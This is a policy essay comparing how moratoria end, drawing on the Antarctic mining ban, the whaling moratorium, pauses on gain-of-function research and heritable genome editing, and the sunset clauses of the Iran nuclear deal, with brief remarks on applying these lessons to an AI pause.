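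In 1977 the Antarctic Treaty's decision-making members, the consultative parties, asked everyone to refrain from exploring for minerals while they worked on rules. Six years of talks produced the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in June 1988. The convention, which seemed likely to replace the 1977 moratorium, would have allowed mining under permits, on the assumption that some mining could be compatible with protecting the environment.

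In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and on 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention regulating Antarctic mining. Hawke went against the advice of officials, and the leader of the opposition was also pressing for a ban, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. France took the same position as Australia. That June, Malthus's *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’* reported that the two countries had in effect vetoed the convention, which needed the consent of all seven claimants. Nineteen states signed it and none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

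Negotiators then produced the Madrid Protocol in under a year. A ban was probably easier to agree on than a licensing system because negotiators did not have to decide who would issue licences. Ratification took longer. The protocol could not take effect until all 26 countries that were consultative parties in October 1991 had ratified it, and Japan was the last to do so, on 15 December 1997, as Verdragenbank's *Protocol on environmental protection to the Antarctic Treaty* shows.

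### Articles 7 and 25

Article 7 of the protocol reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited" (Centre for International Law, *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* gives the full text of Article 25, which sets the rules for changing the protocol.

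The first paragraph of Article 25 allows amendments at any time, both before and after 2048, but every consultative party has to agree to an amendment and then ratify it.

The second paragraph also allows any consultative party to demand a review conference after fifty years. Under the third, the conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the 1991 consultative parties. Under the fourth, the amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all of the 1991 group.

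The fifth paragraph applies only to mining. The ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The regime must protect the interests of countries on every side of the dispute over claims. Any proposal at a conference to change or delete Article 7 must therefore include such a regime. Delegates would have to write something like the 1988 convention again, and this time all the claimants would have to accept it.

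Under the same paragraph, if a conference adopts a change to the ban that does not take effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. In mid-1991, the United States refused to accept a draft without such a withdrawal option. Daily Maverick (2024) stresses this history because American officials have since led efforts to reaffirm the ban.

### What it would take to drill in 2050

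The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties* lists 42 parties to the protocol, 29 of them consultative parties. Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine became consultative parties after 1991, and the other 26 make up the original group. If membership stays the same, a government that wants to mine needs the following consents.

| Step | Consents needed |
|---|---|
| Amend the ban by the ordinary route, at any time | All 29 consultative parties, first to agree and then to ratify |
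| Call a review conference, from January 2048 | 1 consultative party |
| Adopt an amendment at the conference | 22 of the 42 parties, including 20 of the original 26 |
| Bring the amendment into force | All of the original 26 |
| Leave, if the amendment is not in force after three years | None beyond the departing party |

Suppose a government that wants to drill in 2050 requests a conference on the first possible day, and the conference adopts an amendment with mining rules by the end of 2048. That would be extremely fast, since the 1988 convention took six years to negotiate. All 26 original members would then have to ratify the amendment within about a year for drilling to begin lawfully in 2050. If even one refused, the government could give notice of withdrawal at the end of 2051 and leave the protocol at the end of 2053. Although it has almost no chance of getting unanimous agreement,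 a government that is serious about 2050 would do better to start seeking it now.

Calling a review conference is easy, but doing so does not change the ban. The first real barrier is the vote to adopt an amendment, which any seven of the original 26 consultative parties can block. The seven states with territorial claims in Antarctica could therefore block an amendment on their own.

The next barrier, ratification, is weaker than it looks. If 25 of the original members ratified the amendment and Chile refused, Chile would block it, but after three years all the other parties would be free to withdraw. Those that withdrew would be bound by neither the ban nor the new mining rules. Chile might therefore ratify a regime it dislikes to avoid the risk of unregulated mining.

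Three years is also a short time for ratifying an Antarctic agreement. The protocol took more than six years to come into force. In 2005 the consultative parties adopted an annex on who pays for environmental emergencies, which also requires ratification by every country that was a consultative party at the time. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) reports that the annex was still not in force after twenty years, and that the members meeting in Milan in 2025 put off until 2030 a decision on when to resume talks on liability. In May 2026 Japan was still urging other countries to approve the annex, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). An amendment on mining could easily miss its deadline through ordinary delay, even if no country chose to veto it.

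### Why the ban may last

The strictness of these rules is one reason to expect the ban to survive. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, from a coalition of environmental groups that campaigned for the protocol, argues that the members find consensus so hard to reach that they are unlikely to weaken it. Recent meetings have also failed to reach consensus. In May 2026 the consultative parties could not agree to admit Canada, Belarus or Türkiye, and an "overwhelming majority" failed to win special protection for the emperor penguin. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the separate commission that manages Antarctic marine life failed that autumn to create a new protected area for the tenth year running. Such deadlock protects the mining ban, because the ban needs no new decision to continue.

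Cost is probably a stronger protection than the law, at least for the next few decades. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, by William Muntean for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to sell for more than $200 a barrel to make Antarctic production worthwhile. The price has never gone much above $150. Ice up to three miles thick covers over 98 percent of the land. Sea ice spreads to almost seven million square miles in winter, and icebergs can be the size of a small country. Antarctica has no commercial ports, airports or hospitals, so a company would have to build its own.

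The unsettled claims make such an investment even less attractive. A company could not get secure title to a field, because no government's right to grant it is generally accepted. Muntean points out that the company also could not legally keep rivals away from its find or inspectors off its site. A 1990 law also forbids American companies to mine in Antarctica or finance anyone who does. Muntean concludes that commercial mining is unlikely in the coming decades, which seems right for private firms. He concedes that a state-owned company might try anyway if its government cared little about its reputation or the environment. Such a company might also care less about profit than a private one.

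### Surveys and the research exemption

Critics of the ban's wording worry most about Russia. In February 2020 a Russian firm announced that it had found potential resources of more than 500 billion barrels of oil and gas in the Southern Ocean. This is an estimate of what the rock may contain, not of how much anyone has shown they can produce. After British members of parliament discussed the find in 2024, Chile's president promised to oppose any attempt to extract it. The state company Rosgeo replied that its surveys were lawful science, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024). Russia has also claimed credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential oil and gas.

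Rosgeo's defence is hard to refute because Article 7 exempts scientific research, and a geologist studying how a continent formed uses much the same seismic equipment as one looking for oil. The treaty's members recognised this problem before the ban existed, and they distinguished research from prospecting by how open the work was, since scientists had to give advance notice of their work and make the results freely available. By that test, keeping the data secret would be better evidence of prospecting than conducting the surveys.

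Inspectors can check only part of what the mining ban covers. Under the Antarctic Treaty, each consultative party can inspect the others' stations without asking permission, and the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian sites in January 2026. A drilling operation would be very hard to hide from inspectors or satellites. But they can inspect ships only where they load or unload in Antarctica, which excludes a survey vessel working at sea. Inspectors also cannot observe what the vessel's owners intend to do with the data.

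The protocol provides a way to challenge Russia's surveys. If two parties disagree about the meaning of Article 7 and cannot agree within twelve months on how to resolve the dispute, either can take it to a tribunal. No government has brought such a case against Russia. One reason may be that a ruling in Russia's favour would legitimise surveys that other governments now object to.

The surveys are preparation that the ban permits, just as the naval treaties permitted Japan to design the *Yamato*. But they are a much weaker sign of an approaching breakout, because nobody has the equipment to produce oil profitably under Antarctic conditions, whereas Japan had the shipyards to build its battleship. If the economics changed, other governments would probably have years of warning while the miner built its platforms and ports.

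A government could also ignore the exit clause and leave early. Its legal case would be weak, since the protocol provides no general right to withdraw, and it would still be bound by the Antarctic Treaty. It is uncertain whether the other parties would do more than protest. Daily Maverick (2023) reports that 24 countries backed an American-drafted paper reaffirming the ban in 2023. At the 2025 meeting in Milan, the American delegation presented no papers of its own and opposed spending more time on the liability annex. That shows less interest in Antarctic diplomacy, not an interest in mining, but the ban depends on large countries being willing to defend it.

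### The whaling moratorium

Like the Antarctic mining ban, the moratorium on commercial whaling continues unless members lift it, and its review date has passed. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose members regulate whaling under a 1946 convention, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, one more than the three-quarters majority required. The commission also promised to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider other catch limits.

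The moratorium stayed in place after the review. The commission's scientists developed a cautious formula for calculating safe catches, but the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the commission would not act on the committee's advice. The members accepted the formula in 1994 but refused to apply it until they had agreed on an inspection system, and talks on that system collapsed in the following decade. Many member governments had come to oppose killing whales at all, and a formula for safe catches did not address their objection. The Swiss parliament handled gene-modified crops in a similar way.

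Any new catch limit for whaling also needs three-quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission. In 2006 its members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the whaling moratorium was no longer necessary, but they would have needed 49 votes to lift it. In 2018 they rejected Japan's proposal to resume some commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. If the moratorium's zero catch limits had expired in 1990, the same rule would have let whaling countries block a renewal with just over a quarter of the votes.

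The default rule kept the moratorium in place, but some countries still hunted whales. The whaling convention lets a government exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights. It then began hunting in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific research, and the meat went on sale in Japan. In 2014, in a case Australia had brought, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. The ruling could help anyone who wants to contest the Russian surveys, since it shows that judges are willing to examine whether a programme's design fits its stated scientific aims. But Japan stopped for only one season before returning with a redesigned programme, so a similar ruling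 might not stop the surveys for long.

Three months after losing the 2018 vote, Japan gave notice that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Any member can leave the whaling convention with about six months' notice, without first winning a vote. The Madrid Protocol's exit rule does require a vote, and the 27 of 68 votes Japan won in 2018 would have been far too few.

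When Japan left the whaling convention, it lost the research exemption that had allowed its Antarctic hunt. It gave up that hunt and has since whaled only in its own waters. In 2020, its first full year outside the convention, it caught roughly half as many whales as in its last full year as a member.

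## Research pauses in virology and genome editing since 2012

Scientists or the US government have halted some gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens three times since 2012. This research changes a virus or other infectious agent so that, for example, it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered strain will escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

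| Research halted | Start | Planned end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals | 20 January 2012 | After 60 days | 23 January 2013 |
| Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses with US federal funding | 17 October 2014 | Adoption of a new policy, with no date | 19 December 2017 |
| "Dangerous" gain-of-function work on any pathogen with US federal funding | 5 May 2025 | Completion of a new policy, due in 120 days | Apparently still in place in late November 2026 |

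### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about half of the known patients have died. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers.

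The two teams and other influenza researchers then announced a voluntary pause on work that might produce more transmissible viruses and on experiments with the viruses they already had, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea along with Fouchier and Kawaoka. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) knew of only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA pause.

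The researchers wanted to use the 60 days for an international discussion of the work's benefits and risks, and their letter, quoted in Lab Manager, proposed a forum for it. Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva that February recommended publishing both papers in full and extending the pause. The papers were in print by June.

The 60 days ran out on 20 March, but the researchers continued the pause so that authorities could review laboratory safety and security, in effect replacing the end date with a condition for lifting it. Dutch advisers considered the existing enhanced level 3 laboratory in Rotterdam adequate, whereas Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka,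 2012) argued that researchers with approval from their own governments and institutions should resume their work.

The pause in research on how avian flu spreads ended in January 2013, when 40 scientists announced in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*, they would resume work only in countries with clear rules, which did not yet include the United States, the largest funder of influenza research. The US health department published its rules for funding H5N1 work the following month.

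As in 1975, the people who ended the pause were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. But they also needed national approval, an outside check that weakens the charge of self-interest. The drawback of relying on national approval was that the worldwide halt ended as soon as a few countries were satisfied. A country with doubts could keep its own laboratories closed, but a virus that escaped from a laboratory abroad could still spread there.

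### A pause that waited for a policy

The second halt followed safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at US federal laboratories (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such work voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue.

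This time the pause had no end date. In a statement quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, NIH said the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had led to a new federal policy. The biosecurity board ran much of that process. A consulting firm assessed the risks and benefits, the National Academies held two public meetings, and the board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance on 9 January 2017, days before Barack Obama left office.

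The halt could not end until the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review process that followed the guidance, which it did on 19 December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) came out the same day. The halt had lasted 1,159 days, and the last 344, almost 30 percent, came after the White House had settled the main questions.

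Under the HHS framework, an expert panel weighed the safety, benefits and ethics of each proposal to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). This case-by-case review replaced the pause and covered more pathogens than the pause had. Some experts still wanted to know how scientists should publish the results responsibly, a dispute unresolved since 2012 (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

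By early 2023, HHS had reviewed only three projects under the framework. Its first approvals went to H5N1 projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the public learned of them from a news report in *Science* in February 2019. Few laboratories do this kind of work, which may partly explain the low number, but the panel also saw only proposals that the funding agency referred to it. NIH staff decided that a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, which funded bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, fell outside the framework, so the panel never considered it. Whether or not that decision was right, a review that depends on referrals can miss the most disputed cases.

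In 2024 the government published a broader policy to replace the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace the policy.

### The suspension of 2025

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The suspension would last "at least until the completion of the policy" that was to replace the 2024 policy. The White House science office had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce the replacement.

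It missed the deadline and did not respond when the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) asked about it that month. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, 321 days late.

By then the condition for lifting the suspension had changed. The order referred only to completion of the new policy, but in June 2025 NIH told researchers that it would suspend projects at least until the policy's "implementation", according to a copy of the notice at the University of Maine. The 2026 policy keeps the suspension in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and a new review body exists, so scientists who had expected to wait only for the policy had to wait for these as well. These changes did not violate the order, because "at least until" sets a minimum.

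The policy gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, so the deadlines are 18 October and 17 November 2026. However, its opening section allows 180 days for agency guidance, or until mid-January 2027. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH uses the shorter periods and promises to lift the suspension as soon as both steps are complete. A week after the November date, Harvard Medical School still described the projects as paused in *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, and told institutions to watch for guidance. A university's list could easily be out of date, so this is only weak evidence that NIH was late.

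Some projects will not restart immediately when the suspension is lifted. Suppose a tuberculosis study has been on hold since 2025 because it might count as dangerous. Its university must first set up a review committee, and has until 16 January 2027 to do so. The committee and the lead scientist then assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to ensure the work does not fall under the ban. The national review body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". If the university sets up its committee on the deadline and submits the plan that same day, the recommendation could come in mid-April 2027, almost two years after the order.

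About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. Critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an odd focus for a rule about catastrophic accidents.

Both federal halts continued by default, so a late policy had little effect on the officials responsible for it, while researchers lost grants and time. The 2025 policy deadline did not correct this problem, because nothing happened when the government missed it. In 2012, by contrast, the researchers harmed by the delay could end the pause themselves. If the 2025 suspension had lapsed on the deadline, officials would have been under pressure to finish the policy, but risky work could also have resumed just because the policy was late. Given how bad an accident could be,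 continuing by default is probably the better choice, provided someone can exempt projects the halt was never meant to cover.

### A ban with uncertain edges

The 2026 policy turns part of the suspension into a standing ban. It forbids federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and this could have "significant negative societal consequences". Work that might have such a result can go ahead if the review body recommends it. The new body must make sure that an experiment is not forbidden, whereas in 2017 the HHS panel could approve a dangerous experiment because its benefits justified the risk.

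Under a footnote, researchers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the negative consequences, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same experiment is banned. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told the journalists that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

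Verification starts with the scientists, who must state in writing whether their work might fall under the ban. Each year the review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative statements, chosen at random. A single false statement has at least a 75 percent chance of escaping the audit. But after a violation, a laboratory can lose its federal funding and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years, which is too great a risk for most academic biologists.

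A company with no federal money has much less to lose, and the policy only encourages such institutions to follow similar procedures. In the policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 had the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the 2025 order also requested, have it too. The ban also doesn't cover laboratories abroad without U.S. federal money, and neither did the halt of 2014.

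### Heritable genome editing

Genome editing changes a cell's DNA at chosen places. If scientists edit an embryo, egg or sperm, any resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and sixteen others from seven countries published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They wanted governments to promise not to allow any births from edited embryos, eggs or sperm for a fixed period, and suggested five years. The moratorium would still allow laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy, and edits to patients' other cells, which their children would not inherit.

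The five-year moratorium was meant to allow time to discuss the technical, medical and ethical questions and set up an international framework. After that, each country could decide for itself, but the activity would not automatically become lawful. A country that wanted to permit a particular use would first give public notice and consult other countries for perhaps two years. It would then openly evaluate whether the use was justified and establish that its own society broadly agreed. If the moratorium had begun in March 2019, a country that gave notice only after it ended could have approved its first use in about 2026.

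The proposed moratorium had a more careful ending than any of the virology pauses, since conditions would still apply after its fixed end date. But "broad societal consensus" is a very demanding condition, and the proposal left each country to judge whether it had been met. Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA pause, signed the call. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, did not support it, objecting that a moratorium suggested firm rules that might be hard to change as the science advanced.

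In 2019, scientists proposed a five-year moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Governments never adopted it as an international agreement, so nothing expired in 2024. Many countries already had laws against the practice, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. In the United States, a clause in the yearly spending law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start such pregnancies. Congress first passed the clause in 2015 and has renewed it repeatedly. In 2019, a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The clause has been in force for longer than the five years the scientists proposed, though Congress could drop it in any budget negotiation.

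In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their main concern was safety, but they also cited unresolved ethical questions. Bruce Levine, a gene therapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who spoke for the proposal, said that scientists did not have the tools to make such editing safe and would not have them for at least ten years. The proposed length is therefore based largely on a technical forecast, whereas the five years proposed in 2019 were meant to allow time for public debate. A forecast gives a clearer reason for the length, but it can easily be too short or too long. The three organisations also have an interest in the outcome, because their members develop treatments for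 existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work.

In October 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable genome editing can be made safe. It promised not to proceed to births unless the research supported doing so. The moratorium proposed in 2019 would have allowed such laboratory work. If the company shows that the editing can be done safely, it will remove the technical reason for waiting, but the question of public consent will remain unresolved.

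## The staggered end dates of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits would end one after another over 25 years, whereas each proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing had a single end date. The other parties to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

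The deal mainly limited uranium enrichment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for either use, so the deal limited how many Iran could run, which models it could develop, how far it could enrich and how much enriched uranium it could keep. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal and reproduces its text, sets out most of the end dates, counted from 16 January 2016.

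| Years | Date | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | January 2024 | Iran could start making two advanced centrifuge models, up to 200 of each a year, without their rotors |
| 10 | January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and many limits on centrifuge research would end |
| 15 | January 2031 | The 3.67 percent enrichment limit, the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and inspectors' right to daily access at the Natanz enrichment site would end |
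| 20 | January 2036 | Inspectors would stop tracking centrifuge rotors |
| 25 | January 2041 | Inspectors would stop tracking uranium ore concentrate |
| No end | None | Iran could not do research useful for designing a bomb, and ordinary inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would continue |

A confidential Iranian plan covered the years after the deal's tenth year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) shows that Iran would install 2,500 to 3,500 better centrifuges by the end of year 13. After that, there would be no limit on their number.

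### A year's warning

The negotiators designed these limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In an interview with NPR (2015), President Barack Obama said that breakout time before the deal was two to three months. The deal was meant to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). This would give other governments a year to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. Some proposals for ending an AI pause borrow this idea.

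Together, the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges determined its breakout time, which is how long it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 units to make from natural uranium. Starting from the permitted stockpile would reduce that to about 4,450 units. The permitted centrifuges could do 4,500 to 5,060 units a year, so breakout would take roughly 10.5 to 12 months.

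| Stage | Units a year | Stock of 3.67 percent uranium gas | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until year 10 | 4,500–5,060 | 300 kg | 10.5–12 months |
| End of year 13 | About 14,600 | 300 kg | Just under 4 months |
| After year 15, same centrifuges | About 14,600 | 1.4 tonnes or more | About 1 month |
| After year 15, with the expansion Iran intended | 100,000 | 1.4 tonnes or more | About 5 days |

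These figures leave out the time Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges, but they show that the stockpile limit mattered as much as the limit on machines, because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into the first few percent of enrichment. An American official quoted by CBS News argued in 2016 that breakout time would fall only gradually after year 10 because the stockpile limit lasted until year 15.

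Breakout time covered only Iran's declared sites, although the American government thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one. It also left out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon. American intelligence agencies expected that to take about a year, though Iran could do much of that work while enriching the uranium.

### The case against the end dates

Opponents argued that Iran could wait for the limits to expire instead of cheating. By the early 2030s it could have an industrial enrichment programme that broke no rule, an economy free of sanctions, and a breakout time of days. Other governments would then have neither legal grounds to object nor time to respond. The deal's preface describes a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial programme. The Institute warned that a programme of that size could also support a secret plant that would be hard to detect.

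Obama conceded much of this in the NPR interview. He called it a "relevant fear" that by years 13 to 15 the breakout time would have shrunk "almost down to zero". Republicans including House Speaker John Boehner seized on the remark (BTPM, 2015). The State Department claimed that Obama had been describing a future without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015). That claim is hard to accept because, in the transcript, Obama went on to argue that a later president could still deal with shorter breakout times.

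Like the naval treaties, the deal also let Iran prepare for the end of its limits, since it could start stockpiling advanced centrifuges in year 8. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this stockpile would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

The end dates also did not depend on Iran's behaviour. Some steps due after eight years, including the end of further European sanctions, could come sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But the IAEA could not delay these steps beyond eight years by withholding that conclusion.

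### The case for accepting them

Supporters replied that a deal without end dates was not available. Iran insisted that other countries eventually treat it like any other non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the deal included that commitment. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted more pressure to get better terms, but Obama did not believe it would work. Before the deal, Iran was already two to three months from having enough uranium for a bomb. A later president would still have the same options under the deal, including military force, and would know much more about the programme.

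They also relied on the inspections that would outlast the limits. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would need uranium and centrifuges that inspectors did not know about, and the two longest-lasting measures tracked Iran's supply of both. For 15 years, inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 days. Five of the deal's eight participants could overrule Iran's objections, so the United States, its three European allies and the EU could do so without the others. The State Department said that Iran's promise not to seek a bomb, and the ability to monitor its programme, would remain "in effect indefinitely", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's nuclear deal starts to end after 10 years, not 15 years*.

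The argument about inspections is weaker for the years after 2031. Inspectors could still have detected a breakout, but detection is of little use if a bomb's worth of uranium takes five days to make. The permanent right to visit undeclared sites also depended on the Additional Protocol, which Iran had promised only to apply provisionally and then try to ratify, but never ratified. The supporters' best argument was therefore that the alternatives were worse, and events after 2018 provide some evidence about that.

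### Collapse before expiry

Iran at first kept to the deal. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* (2016), the IAEA considered that Iran had essentially met its commitments. Inspectors later reported much the same, apart from two occasions in 2016 when Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water. In January 2018 President Donald Trump demanded that the deal's limits never expire. He withdrew the United States that May, citing the end dates among his reasons, and reimposed American sanctions.

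Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. From July 2019 it broke them in announced steps, first exceeding the stockpile and enrichment limits, then enriching at its underground site at Fordow, and in January 2020 dropping the cap on centrifuges. The gaps between steps gave European governments time to offer economic relief, but those governments could not offset the American sanctions. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring under the deal, and that April it began enriching to 60 percent.

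The American government estimated in March 2022 that Iran's breakout time could be as little as one week. The Institute had expected it to be four months in January 2029 if everyone kept the deal. American officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) counted over a thousand advanced machines that Iran had developed, tested and deployed since 2018, and Iran would keep what it had learned from them even if inspectors put the machines in storage.

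This record counts against the opponents' claim that pressure would produce a better deal. Defenders of the withdrawal can reply that the United States enforced its oil sanctions less strictly after 2021, but Iran had responded to the stricter enforcement before that by breaching the deal rather than making concessions.

### The deadline for restoring sanctions

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer verify where Iran's enriched uranium was.

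Britain, France and Germany still had one power under the deal, known as snapback. Any participant could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would then return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they could against new sanctions, because the old ones returned without a vote. Any Western permanent member could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

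But this power was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and because snapback took 30 days, the three governments had to act by mid-September. They offered to delay snapback if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its uranium. They triggered it on 28 August. A month later, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. Trend reported that four countries voted for their draft, nine voted against and two abstained. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time.

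Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback", according to the United Nations. On 18 October Iran declared the resolution and all its nuclear restrictions terminated, in a statement reproduced by Iran Watch (2025). China and Russia joined Iran in a letter to the UN secretary-general, relying on paragraph 8 of the resolution, which ends its provisions after ten years.

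The Western reading fits the text better, because paragraph 9 cancels that termination if the old sanctions have already returned. Iran's stronger argument is that the three European governments had no right to use snapback, since they had kept sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023. The Europeans replied that Iran had broken the deal first. Either way, some nuclear limits would have outlasted the resolution. Under the deal, the UN milestones do not affect the length of its other commitments, so the limits on enrichment and stockpiles would have run until 2031 if the deal had survived.

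The dispute has practical effects because Russia and China need not enforce sanctions they consider void. Under the Western reading, Iran again faces a demand to suspend all enrichment, with no end date, while under Iran's own reading it has no special limits.

None of the main nuclear limits was still working when its end date came, so the deal is poor evidence about what happens when such limits expire. Two related UN restrictions did end on schedule, an arms embargo in October 2020 and limits on missile activity in October 2023, though Western governments later treated both as restored. The deal is better evidence about how end dates affect politics. The end dates gave opponents a reason to leave years in advance, although Trump had other objections and might have left anyway. The 2025 deadline also forced the European governments to use their last source of pressure within weeks or lose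 it.

### A new argument about length

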